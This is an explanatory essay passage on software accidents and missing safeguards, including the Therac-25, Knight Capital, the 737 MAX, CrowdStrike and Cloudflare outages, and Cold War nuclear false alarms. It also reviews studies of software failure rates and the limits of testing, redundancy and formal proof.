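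Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Two men in Tyler, Texas, died from their overdoses, and a man in Yakima, Washington, who already had terminal cancer, died from complications related to the overdose. The first Tyler patient should have received 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second.

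In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, changed it to "e" for electron and started the treatment. The program needed about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam, and it should have checked for edits throughout. But it cleared the flag that triggered this check after setting only the first magnet. If the operator corrected the entry quickly enough, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist told them to type faster.

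The last Yakima overdose had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position unless a number in memory was zero, which meant that no check was necessary. It added one to this number on every pass through a setup routine. The number was stored in a single byte, which can't hold a value above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at one of those moments. The beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for using a light to line up the patient. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

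An older model, the Therac-20, had the same fault that caused the Tyler deaths. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and some of these corrections triggered the fault. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that prevented the beam from turning on. AECL left some of these protections out of the Therac-25 because its software could do the checking.

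Accident evidence is rarely as clear as this comparison, which also shows why an interlock can be more valuable than another round of debugging. The Therac-20's interlock circuits worked without anyone knowing about the fault, and they would also have blocked the beam if a different fault had caused the same mismatch.

AECL had several chances to add such protection. In September 1985, after the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, an independent consultant recommended that something other than the computer verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for the same thing in November. AECL did not comply at the time, and four more overdoses followed. An independent position check would probably have prevented at least the last of them.

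AECL instead blamed a small switch and redesigned the way the machine read it. The company then told hospitals that the hazard had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. Staff at Yakima later wrote that this assurance was one reason they had not suspected the machine when a patient developed strange burns in December 1985. An earlier safety analysis had left out software errors but still gave a probability of four in a billion that the computer would select the wrong mode.

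The operators were also a weak safeguard, because the machine stopped so often for harmless reasons that they had become used to pressing "P" to proceed. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. During the overdoses at Tyler, the radiation overwhelmed the sensors that measured it, so the display showed too low a dose. On the day of the first accident there, the video monitor was also unplugged and the intercom was broken.

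AECL eventually corrected the program and added hardware, including a circuit that shuts off the beam after one pulse if the radiation is dangerously high. Leveson and Turner quote an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who could not promise that every software problem had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

Leveson and Turner caution against treating any accident as the result of a single bug. They also describe the Therac-25 as unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. In their experience, most computer-related accidents came from omissions and other errors in the requirements, so the program did what its designers had asked, but what they asked for was incomplete or wrong. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such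 a backup may fail along with the system it is supposed to protect.

### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

A 2012 trading accident at the US stockbroker Knight Capital illustrates a missing limit better than Marcus's example, the flash crash. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

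Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to the market. In July 2012 the firm prepared SMARS for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, intending to replace old code called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth.

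Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved this counting function elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and triggered the old code, which kept sending child orders without detecting that it had already filled the parent orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

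These trades left Knight with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million getting out of them. The loss brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades were accumulating. This was less than a three-thousandth of the total position, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. A monitoring screen showed the growing position without showing the limit or raising an alarm, so anyone watching had to know the limit already to see that the account had exceeded it. Knight's system had also sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but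 Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed the trades soon after the market opened, but could not quickly work out where they were coming from. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Wiener had worried about operators noticing a problem too late, but these operators made the problem worse after noticing it.

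Knight copied the new code to a few servers at a time over several days, but this staged release did not help. The programme that used the code did not begin until 1 August, so Knight could not see during those days how the servers would handle the new orders. A staged release gives warning only if the first machines do the work that might expose the fault.

The SEC thought a check of the installation by a second technician could have prevented the accident. An automatic stop at a sensible position limit would have halted the trading whatever the cause, though only after the first bad trades. The SEC's rules already required controls to prevent orders beyond a preset limit. In the settlement, Knight paid $12 million and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including the links between its limits and its trading.

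### The Boeing 737 MAX and a single sensor

The 737 MAX had a function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It was meant to do this when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure that angle, one on each side, but MCAS used data from only one.

In October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that an earlier repair had left miscalibrated. On 29 October, the sensor's false readings led MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, to push the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on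 board.

In its review of the aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA 2020) explained why MCAS was so hard to overcome. The pilots could counter it with a switch that adjusted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. But when they released the switch, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer raise the nose with the control column alone.

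Three safeguards were missing. Comparing the two sensors would have shown that they disagreed. Allowing only one push for each high reading would have prevented the repeated pushes. Limiting how far MCAS could move the stabilizer would have left the pilots able to fly the aircraft whatever the sensors indicated. Boeing added all three safeguards, along with a monitor that detects and shuts down other mistaken stabilizer commands.

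MCAS carried out a specification that lacked these protections, which fits Leveson and Turner's observation about omissions in requirements. It did not have a programming error like those in the Therac-25.

Boeing's design relied on the pilots to recognise the problem and respond in time. This had worked the day before the Lion Air crash, when the same aircraft had the same problem. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognised it and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. The FAA has since required that safe flight after such a failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

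A warning that the two sensors disagreed might have helped. Boeing had meant it to be standard, but it worked on an aircraft only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

Knowing which safeguards were missing doesn't explain why nobody had added them. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the gap in the maintenance log. Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Telling programmers to be more careful would have addressed very few of these problems.

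### Updates that spread too quickly

MCAS was installed on a few hundred aircraft at the time, whereas an update to widely used software can reach millions of computers before anyone sees how it affects the first hundred.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches Windows computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly updates Falcon with files that describe new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of description had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20.

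This mismatch caused no trouble for months because the 21st field had always contained a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, so the program never needed to look up the 21st value. All 12 of the company's automated test cases also used a wildcard there. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a specific pattern in the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed the computer.

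A bounds check, which confirms that an item exists on a list before the program reads it, would have prevented the crash. A staged release would probably have revealed the problem on a small number of computers. CrowdStrike had neither for this file. A separate program validated new files, but it also assumed there would be 21 inputs, so it approved the faulty file.

The CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). Someone had to repair each computer by hand, because a machine that keeps crashing cannot download a correction. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans to look for disruptions at US hospitals and found them at 759 of the 2,232 with available data. Of the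 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring fetuses. The internet scans show that services went offline, but not whether this harmed any patients.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added the bounds check and wider tests, and began releasing such files in stages. It also gave customers more control over when they receive the files.

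Sixteen months later, the internet company Cloudflare had a similar accident. Cloudflare delivers and protects traffic for many websites, and one of its programs estimates whether a visitor is a person or a bot. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file for this program spread through the network and caused serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes. The company explained at the time that a database change had put duplicate entries in the file and pushed it over a size limit. The program that read the file had no way to handle an oversized file, so it crashed.

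In this case the program had a limit, and exceeding it brought down the service. Engineers who set a limit also have to decide what the program should do when it reaches that limit. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says the program should have fallen back on valid default settings. Visitors could then have reached the websites, though bot detection would have been somewhat less accurate.

Cloudflare already released its software in stages, starting with its own employees, and automatically withdrew a version if something went wrong. But it sent configuration files to the whole network within seconds. CrowdStrike had made much the same distinction, describing its file as configuration data rather than code. A faulty setting can be as harmful as faulty code, though, because it changes what the code does.

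Both companies moved quickly to keep up with attackers, because a security update that spends two days in testing leaves customers exposed for those two days. The surge in newly discovered software flaws in 2026 has made this trade-off harder. Cloudflare nevertheless concluded that it rarely needed to change its settings almost instantly. By then it had suffered another outage, on 5 December, when a change meant to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability disrupted 28 percent of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. The company then gave priority to staged releases for configuration, safer defaults and better emergency access for its engineers, who had been locked out of the tools they needed by the company's own security systems.

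On 12 November 2026, Outlook and other Microsoft services stopped working for millions of people. The safeguard that failed was meant to contain trouble after it had started. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026) summarises the company's report. A software defect had been present for months but appeared only under unusual conditions. Three conditions together exposed it that day: roughly 14 percent of server capacity was offline for unrelated reasons, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto the servers that handle email, and demand in North America was at its peak.

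Microsoft's system then redirected traffic to healthy servers around the world, which is normally a sensible response to a local failure but this time spread the problem. A separate mechanism meant to contain the outage also failed. Engineers had to restart the affected servers before they could apply the fix, and again to activate it. Microsoft plans to divide its servers into smaller groups, separate their capacity and change how Teams traffic behaves during a failure.

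One safeguard did work. The system queued undelivered messages and sent them later, so no email was lost. The outage still slowed or stopped work in several sectors.

These cases also show that shutting down is not always safe. The Therac-25 should have stopped whenever it detected a serious inconsistency, because a patient can come back for treatment the next day. But an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and if a website's protection blocks everyone when it fails, visitors cannot use the site. Designers therefore need to let some systems keep running with limited functions.

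### Two cases that test the category

The term "missing safeguard" can cover every accident, because an investigator can always think afterwards of a check that would have caught the failure. It is more useful when limited to safeguards that the engineers had reason to include without knowing about the particular fault. A trading limit at Knight qualifies because it would have stopped runaway orders from any cause. Comparing the sensors on the 737 MAX also qualifies, because sensors are known to fail.

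The Patriot missile system's failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991 is a less clear case. The system, which was supposed to track and intercept incoming missiles, kept time by counting tenths of a second and multiplying the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. The Patriot stored 0.1 to 24 binary digits and cut off the rest, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second counted.

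The system had been running for about 100 hours. The accumulated error was therefore:

- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second
- 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

An Iraqi Scud missile covered more than half a kilometre in that time. The Patriot system miscalculated where the Scud would appear next, searched the wrong part of the sky and did not fire. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In a 1992 report, the US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the timing error. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

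A limit on how long the system could run would have saved the soldiers, because restarting it would have reset its clock. After eight hours, the clock error would have been less than 0.03 seconds. But a rule to restart every eight hours makes sense mainly to someone who already suspects a problem with the clock. A few days before the soldiers died, the Army had warned users that very long running times could cause problems, without saying how long was too long.

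A more general safeguard would have been a warning that the system had run longer than anyone had tested it. This resembles the out-of-scope warning that Bundy proposed, and it would not have required anyone to know about the rounding error. The Patriot case can therefore count as a missing safeguard, but arithmetic error is the simpler description. It also differs from the Therac-25 and Knight cases because the danger came from the system's failure to act, so an interlock that blocked it from firing would not have helped.

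The flight stoppage of 13 November 2026 is also hard to classify, because its cause is not settled. The FAA halted departures across the United States for almost five hours after its telecommunications network became unstable. Excessive traffic overwhelmed older equipment, the FAA says in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The agency identified two possible sources, a radar facility in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas. The contractor L3Harris, which runs the network, had been installing a new router in Arkansas.

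Investigators are considering both a faulty router and a mistake in installing it. The accident may involve a software fault, a hardware fault or a wrong setting, so it is too early to count it as a harm from bad programming. Even so, trouble that may have started at one or two sites affected 17 of the country's 22 main air traffic control centres. If the FAA's account is right, an automatic limit on the traffic that any one site could send might have contained the trouble, whichever explanation proves correct. Technicians blocked both sites manually and switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers.

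The ground stop was itself a safeguard. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began, and controllers brought them down safely using the radio and radar links that still worked. The stop disrupted air travel. Estimates of that day's cancellations range from 9,132 to about 12,462, though not all of these resulted directly from the stop.

### Nuclear false alarms

None of the accidents described so far directly threatened more than a few hundred lives. A fault in a nuclear warning system could do far more damage, because those who receive the warning may have only minutes to decide whether to launch their own missiles. Four false alarms during the Cold War show how ordinary such faults can be.

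On 5 October 1960 a new American radar station in Greenland reported a massive missile attack. Its radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway, and the computer had no rule for rejecting echoes from so far away. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. Engineers then changed the system to reject echoes from the Moon.

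On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack because someone had loaded data from a training exercise into a computer connected to the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and cancelled the alarm within minutes. The missing safeguard was a reliable separation between test data and real data, and the Air Force later built a separate centre for testing. Knight Capital made a similar mistake in October 2011. After a weekend test, one of its trading desks was still using the test data on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

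On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to test its lines. The computer scientist Alan Borning explained in Communications of the ACM in 1987 that these messages had the same format as an attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with other digits. The system lacked the standard checks for transmission errors, which were common in commercial equipment. Bomber crews started their engines, but the numbers on the displays made little sense, and the warning sensors showed no attack. The same fault set off an alarm again three days later. NORAD then changed the test messages and added error checks.

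On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then several more. It had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm because he reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only a handful of missiles, did not trust the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. Soviet engineers later added a check against data from another satellite.

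People stopped all four alarms by comparing them with something outside the faulty system, either another set of sensors or their own knowledge of politics. This safeguard worked, but people needed a few minutes to think, which the Strategic Defense Initiative would not have allowed.

It is uncertain how close any of these alarms came to causing a war. None of the systems could launch missiles by itself, and Petrov's report would have gone to his superiors, who could have waited for confirmation from ground radar. But the alarm came less than a month after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, when leaders on both sides were unusually suspicious of each other. These incidents support the conclusion that an ordinary fault can contribute to a catastrophe that kills millions, but not that a faulty chip would have started a nuclear war on its own.

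These alarms support the claim by Marcus, Dietterich and Horvitz that power matters more than intelligence. They are also evidence against the idea that software faults cause only modest harm while AI takeover is a separate class of catastrophe.

### What the accident reports leave out

The table lists the safeguards that failed or were missing and what happened afterwards.

| Accident | Missing or failed safeguard | Harm | Response |
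|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Interlocks independent of the software | Six overdoses, three deaths linked to them | Hardware interlocks and software fixes |
| Patriot, 1991 (borderline) | Warning after untested running time | 28 deaths | Corrected timing software |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Automatic stop at a trading limit | More than $460 million lost | Fine and review of controls |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Sensor comparison, limits on MCAS | 346 deaths | Both sensors used, MCAS restricted |
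| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Bounds check, staged release | 8.5 million devices affected | Both added |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Staged release, safe defaults | Outage of about 2 hours 10 minutes | Both planned |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Containment between groups of servers | Outage for millions of users | Smaller groups planned |
| US flight stoppage, 2026 (cause unsettled) | Possibly a traffic limit for each site | At least 9,132 cancellations that day | Investigation continuing |

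The accidents in the table killed about 377 people. This shows that the harm is real, but it is almost no help in estimating how many people software kills, because these are famous cases that attracted investigators. Many smaller failures leave no public record, especially when they look like human error or bad luck. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The agency apparently did not learn of the first Therac-25 overdose until after the accidents in Tyler the following year.

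Accident reports also rarely give an accident rate, which would require knowing how often people used similar systems without trouble. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first accident there, and CrowdStrike had sent out several files of the same type without crashing computers. A famous accident can therefore come from a system that usually works, and no one may ever investigate a program that has small failures every day.

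After an accident, investigators know which fault to look for, so the missing safeguard seems more obvious than it was beforehand. They also see its benefits more easily than its drawbacks. More checks can delay an urgent security update or stop a machine unnecessarily, and Therac-25 operators learned to ignore warnings because the machine stopped so often. A report on one accident is not enough to determine how many checks would be worth having.

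The largest gap in the record is accidents that safeguards prevented. If an input check rejects a bad number or a staged release catches a faulty file, the company usually fixes the error and carries on. Borger investigated his Therac-20 only because he had heard about the Therac-25. Otherwise, the blown fuses in Chicago would probably have remained a maintenance problem, and nobody would have known that the interlocks were protecting patients.

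## Studies of many software failures, and the limits of testing

Famous accidents show that a missing safeguard can kill people, but it takes a sample of many failures to show how often missing safeguards are to blame. Researchers have collected such samples from fatal accidents, medical device recalls and internet service outages. The share they attributed to software faults varies from 3 percent to nearly two thirds, largely because they counted different things.

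### Deaths, recalls and hospital incidents

In 1994 Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, published *Computer-related accidental death* in *Science and Public Policy*. He collected fatal accidents up to the end of 1992 in which a computer played a part, and estimated that they had killed about 1,100 people, with a very wide margin of error. He attributed about 4 percent of the deaths to physical causes and only about 3 percent to software error. Nearly all the rest came from problems in how people and computers worked together, in aircraft, military systems, hospitals and factories.

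Software error accounts for 3 percent of the 1,100 deaths, or about 33 people, and 28 of them died in the Patriot failure at Dhahran. That case is hard to classify, and if it is put in another category, the share for software error falls below 1 percent.

The 3 percent also covers much less than people tend to assume. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, cites the figure from MacKenzie's later book to argue that coding errors are a tiny part of what software developers get wrong. According to the report, by far the largest class of problems comes from mistakes in working out what the program should do, and another large class from designs that people find hard to use.

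One of its examples is a 2001 accident in Panama in which radiotherapy patients received overdoses. The therapists had entered invalid data, and the system accepted it without a warning. The therapists later stood trial for criminal negligence. Researchers will classify the accident as human error if they ask who made the last mistake, but as missing input checks if they ask what could have stopped it.

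MacKenzie did not think his low figure proved that software was safe. Deaths with a single technical cause were rare in his data, and he suspected that engineers had avoided accidents partly because they expected computers to be dangerous. If they came to trust computers more, they might take less care.

Recalls provide a larger sample than deaths. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) merged duplicates in the FDA's records of medical device recalls from 2006 to 2011, which left 5,294 recalls. They searched the stated reasons for 461 words associated with computers, checked about 4,200 candidates by hand and added some that the search had missed. They classed 1,210 recalls, or 22.9 percent, as computer-related.

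Software faults caused 778 of the computer-related recalls, which is 64.3 percent of them and 14.7 percent of all recalls. But of the 12 million devices affected by computer-related recalls, only 19.2 percent had software faults, while 57.3 percent had faults in their hardware, their batteries, or parts such as sensors and displays. The same data can therefore support the claim that software causes most computer failures in medical devices or that it causes fewer than one in five, depending on whether one counts recalls or devices. Software also accounted for only 14 of the 42 computer-related recalls in the FDA's highest risk class.

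Alemzadeh and colleagues counted a bad battery as a computer failure because they thought a safety-critical computer should detect the problem and protect the patient. This is reasonable, but it means almost any broken part can count as a computer failure if the computer is expected to handle it. The researchers did not calculate what share of recalls involved a missing safeguard, but they concluded from examples that many of the devices either had no protection against the hazard or had protection that did not work. A short circuit could set one X-ray table moving, and cutting the power did not stop it because a backup battery took over.

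An earlier FDA study attributed 242 of 3,140 recalls from 1992 to 1998, or 7.7 percent, to faulty software. The rise to 14.7 percent may mean that software got worse, but manufacturers were also putting software into more devices, and the two studies counted recalls differently. More usefully, the older study found that almost 80 percent of the software recalls came from defects that engineers had introduced while changing the software after its release.

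Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm, because a manufacturer may recall a device before it hurts anyone. Wallace and Kuhn studied software failures that led to recalls but caused no death or injury. In those cases, one safeguard had failed or was missing, and the recall system served as another.

Reports from hospitals are even less consistent. Thomas and Thimbleby (2018), in *Computer Bugs in Hospitals*, cite a US database in which almost 25 percent of medication errors involved computers and an Australian one in which only 0.2 percent of incidents did. They also estimate that computer defects contribute to 880 deaths a year in England. To get this number, they took an American estimate of 440,000 deaths a year involving preventable errors, scaled it to the British population to get 88,000, and assumed computers were involved in 1 percent.

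They present the 1 percent as a conservative assumption, but nobody has measured it. Assuming 0.2 percent would have given 176 deaths, and assuming 25 percent would have given 22,000. The estimate supports their call for better data, but it is a poor basis for comparing software with any other danger.

A computer system can also do harm without any obvious fault. Thomas and Thimbleby describe a children's ward where 39 of 1,394 patients died before the hospital introduced a new system and 36 of 548 after. The researchers who reported this argued that using the computer left staff less time with patients. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but if they were right, a search for bugs would have missed the problem.

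### Outages of internet services

The strongest evidence that missing or broken safeguards matter comes from the software that runs data centres. Its designers expect parts to fail, so they include safeguards called error handlers. When a disk fills up or a machine stops responding, one piece of code signals an error and an error handler is supposed to deal with it.

In 2014 Ding Yuan of the University of Toronto and colleagues published *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, a study of 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. They called 48 of these catastrophic because all or most users lost normal access. In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error it could have survived but handled it wrongly. Some of the error handlers were empty or only wrote a line in a log. Others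 contained a programmer's note to finish the work later.

Yuan's team judged that simple tests of the error handlers would have exposed the faults behind 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. They also wrote a program that looks for three common kinds of bad handler. It found 143 bugs and bad practices in nine systems, all of which the developers confirmed or fixed.

These results support Marcus's advice to put more effort into checking ordinary software, but the 92 percent figure is less surprising than it looks. These systems are built to survive most errors, so an error usually becomes a catastrophe only when it is handled incorrectly. Similarly, a study of disastrous fires in buildings with sprinklers would find that the sprinklers had failed in most of them, but it would not show what share of all fires are due to bad sprinklers.

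*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), by Haryadi Gunawi of the University of Chicago and colleagues, covers a broader sample of 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. It draws on 1,247 news reports and company statements. Gunawi's team found no published cause for more than half of the outages. Among the causes that companies gave, upgrades made up 16 percent, network problems 15 percent, bugs 15 percent and wrong configurations 10 percent.

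Most of the services Gunawi studied had backups that should have prevented an outage. His team found that the services often failed to notice the original fault, failed to switch to the backup, or switched to a backup that was also broken. Gunawi has no category for missing safeguards, so a power cut is counted as a power problem even if a working backup would have kept the service up.

More recent studies by large companies had similar results. In 2022 Supriyo Ghosh and colleagues at Microsoft examined 152 severe incidents in the company's Teams service. They traced about 40 percent to bugs in code or configuration and the rest to infrastructure, deployment and other services that Teams depended on. Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) reports that new versions of programs triggered 37 percent of the company's outages and configuration changes 31 percent. Since these deliberate changes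 triggered about two thirds of the outages, staged releases ought to be valuable.

### How definitions change the answer

Two people can investigate the same failure and reach different conclusions about its cause. Barroso (2026), in *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, gives an example from Google Maps, where he worked on reliability. Google imported names from the US census, and some cities appeared on the map with "balance" in brackets after their names. One explanation was that the program for evaluating new data could not detect wrong city names. Another was that the data import policy did not specify which states reviewers should sample.

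The first explanation leads to an automatic check and the second to a better policy. Barroso argues that investigators tend to stop at a cause that is familiar, simple, easy to fix or politically convenient. They also tend to leave out conditions that are not events, such as a poor safety culture. If he is right, the categories in a large study partly reflect what investigators found convenient to record.

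| Study | What it counted | Share due to software faults | Share due to missing or broken safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacKenzie | About 1,100 deaths | About 3% | Not measured |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | 1,210 computer-related recalls | 64.3% of recalls, 19.2% of devices | Examples only |
| Yuan and colleagues | 48 catastrophic failures | Not the question asked | 92% (faulty error handling) |
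| Gunawi and colleagues | 597 outages | 15% of stated causes | Not measured, though backups often failed |

Only Yuan's study gives a direct figure for safeguards, and it covers a narrow group of failures. The others suggest that missing safeguards are common but don't show how common. The National Research Council complained in 2007 that hardly any data existed on the most basic questions about software failure, and suggested that failures be reported systematically, as in other branches of engineering. Studies since then have supplied only some of the missing data.

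### Why testing cannot show that every safeguard is there

Testing can miss omitted checks, partly because software can face so many different situations. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) compared software with older kinds of engineering. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 12 tonnes, an engineer can be fairly confident that it will hold 11, because a small change in the load produces a small change in the strain. With software, there is no guarantee that similar inputs will produce similar results. The Therac-25 skipped its position check on every 256th pass through a routine, and testing the 255 passes before it would not have revealed the fault.

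Engineers also cannot test every possible input. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, and most programs have far more possible inputs.

Missing safeguards are especially hard to find by testing. Testers compare what a program does with what someone decided it should do, so if nobody thought of a hazard, there will probably be no test for it. Engineers also measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but tests can run every line without revealing that a check was never written. All of CrowdStrike's automated tests passed before its 2024 outage because they were based on the same assumption that caused the outage.

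Strict testing rules do not necessarily solve this. The National Research Council cites a comparison of aviation software certified at the two highest levels of the industry's standard. The top level requires more thorough coverage testing, but the researchers found no discernible difference in the number of remaining defects, many of which were serious.

Even if testers are only interested in how often a program fails, there is a limit to what they can learn in a reasonable time. Suppose that a program fails at random at an average rate of r times per hour. The probability that it will run for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, testers need a failure-free run so long that a program with rate r would have had only a 5 percent chance of completing it:

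- e^(−rT) = 0.05
- rT = ln 20 ≈ 3
- T ≈ 3/r

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, T is 30,000 hours, or about 3.4 years. For 1 in a billion per hour, roughly what regulators expect for catastrophic failures in airliners, T is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years.

A thousand computers running copies of the program at once could complete the 30,000 hours in a little over a day, but they would still need 342 years for the 3 billion. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA used this kind of calculation to argue that nobody can establish the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. Bev Littlewood of City University in London and Lorenzo Strigini, then at a research institute in Pisa, reached much the same conclusion that year. They also showed that if all we know about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of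 running that long again without a failure.

The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 before its first accident there. By the same rule, 500 treatments without a failure support a failure rate below about 3 in 500, or 0.6 percent per treatment. The manufacturer had put the probability of selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion. If it meant the probability per treatment, supporting that figure by testing would have taken 750 million treatments without a failure.

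These calculations are also optimistic, because they assume that the tests resemble real use, that the testers notice every failure, and that nobody changes the program. If engineers correct a fault that a test reveals, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, must start testing again.

Testing is still very useful. It finds many faults and can support the modest claim that a program fails less than once in 10,000 hours. A separate interlock can then reduce the danger from the remaining failures. If the interlock is simple enough, engineers can test every state it can be in, which they cannot do for the program it guards. This is a good reason to build the interlock as a simple hardware circuit rather than as another complex program.

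### Several independent programs

Another idea is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the result that most versions give. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 hours, and their failures were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Testers could then establish very high reliability by testing each version for a few years.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently of each other. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, based on simulated radar data. They worked from the same specification, without consulting each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases.

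The programs were good, and six of them never failed. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as one would expect if their failures were independent. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult and made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

Separately written versions of a program can still be safer than a single one, but engineers cannot calculate the chance that all of them fail together just by multiplying their failure rates. If the specification leaves out a safeguard, every team that follows the specification will leave it out too.

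### Formal proof

The usual reply to these problems is that engineers can prove a program correct instead of testing it. They write a mathematical description of what the program must do and show that the program satisfies it for every possible input. A single proof can cover all 18 billion billion pairs of inputs, including ones that no tester would think of trying. Marcus had this in mind when he asked for more money for program verification.

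Parnas thought it would be impossible to trust the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative. He explained why in 1985, in one of the essays he submitted with his resignation from a panel that advised on it. The software would have to recognise unfamiliar weapons and decoys while an enemy was destroying parts of the system, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand. Military software normally became reliable through use. Programmers flew out to ships by helicopter to correct it, and he had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam, but a nuclear war would be over too quickly for programmers to make such corrections.

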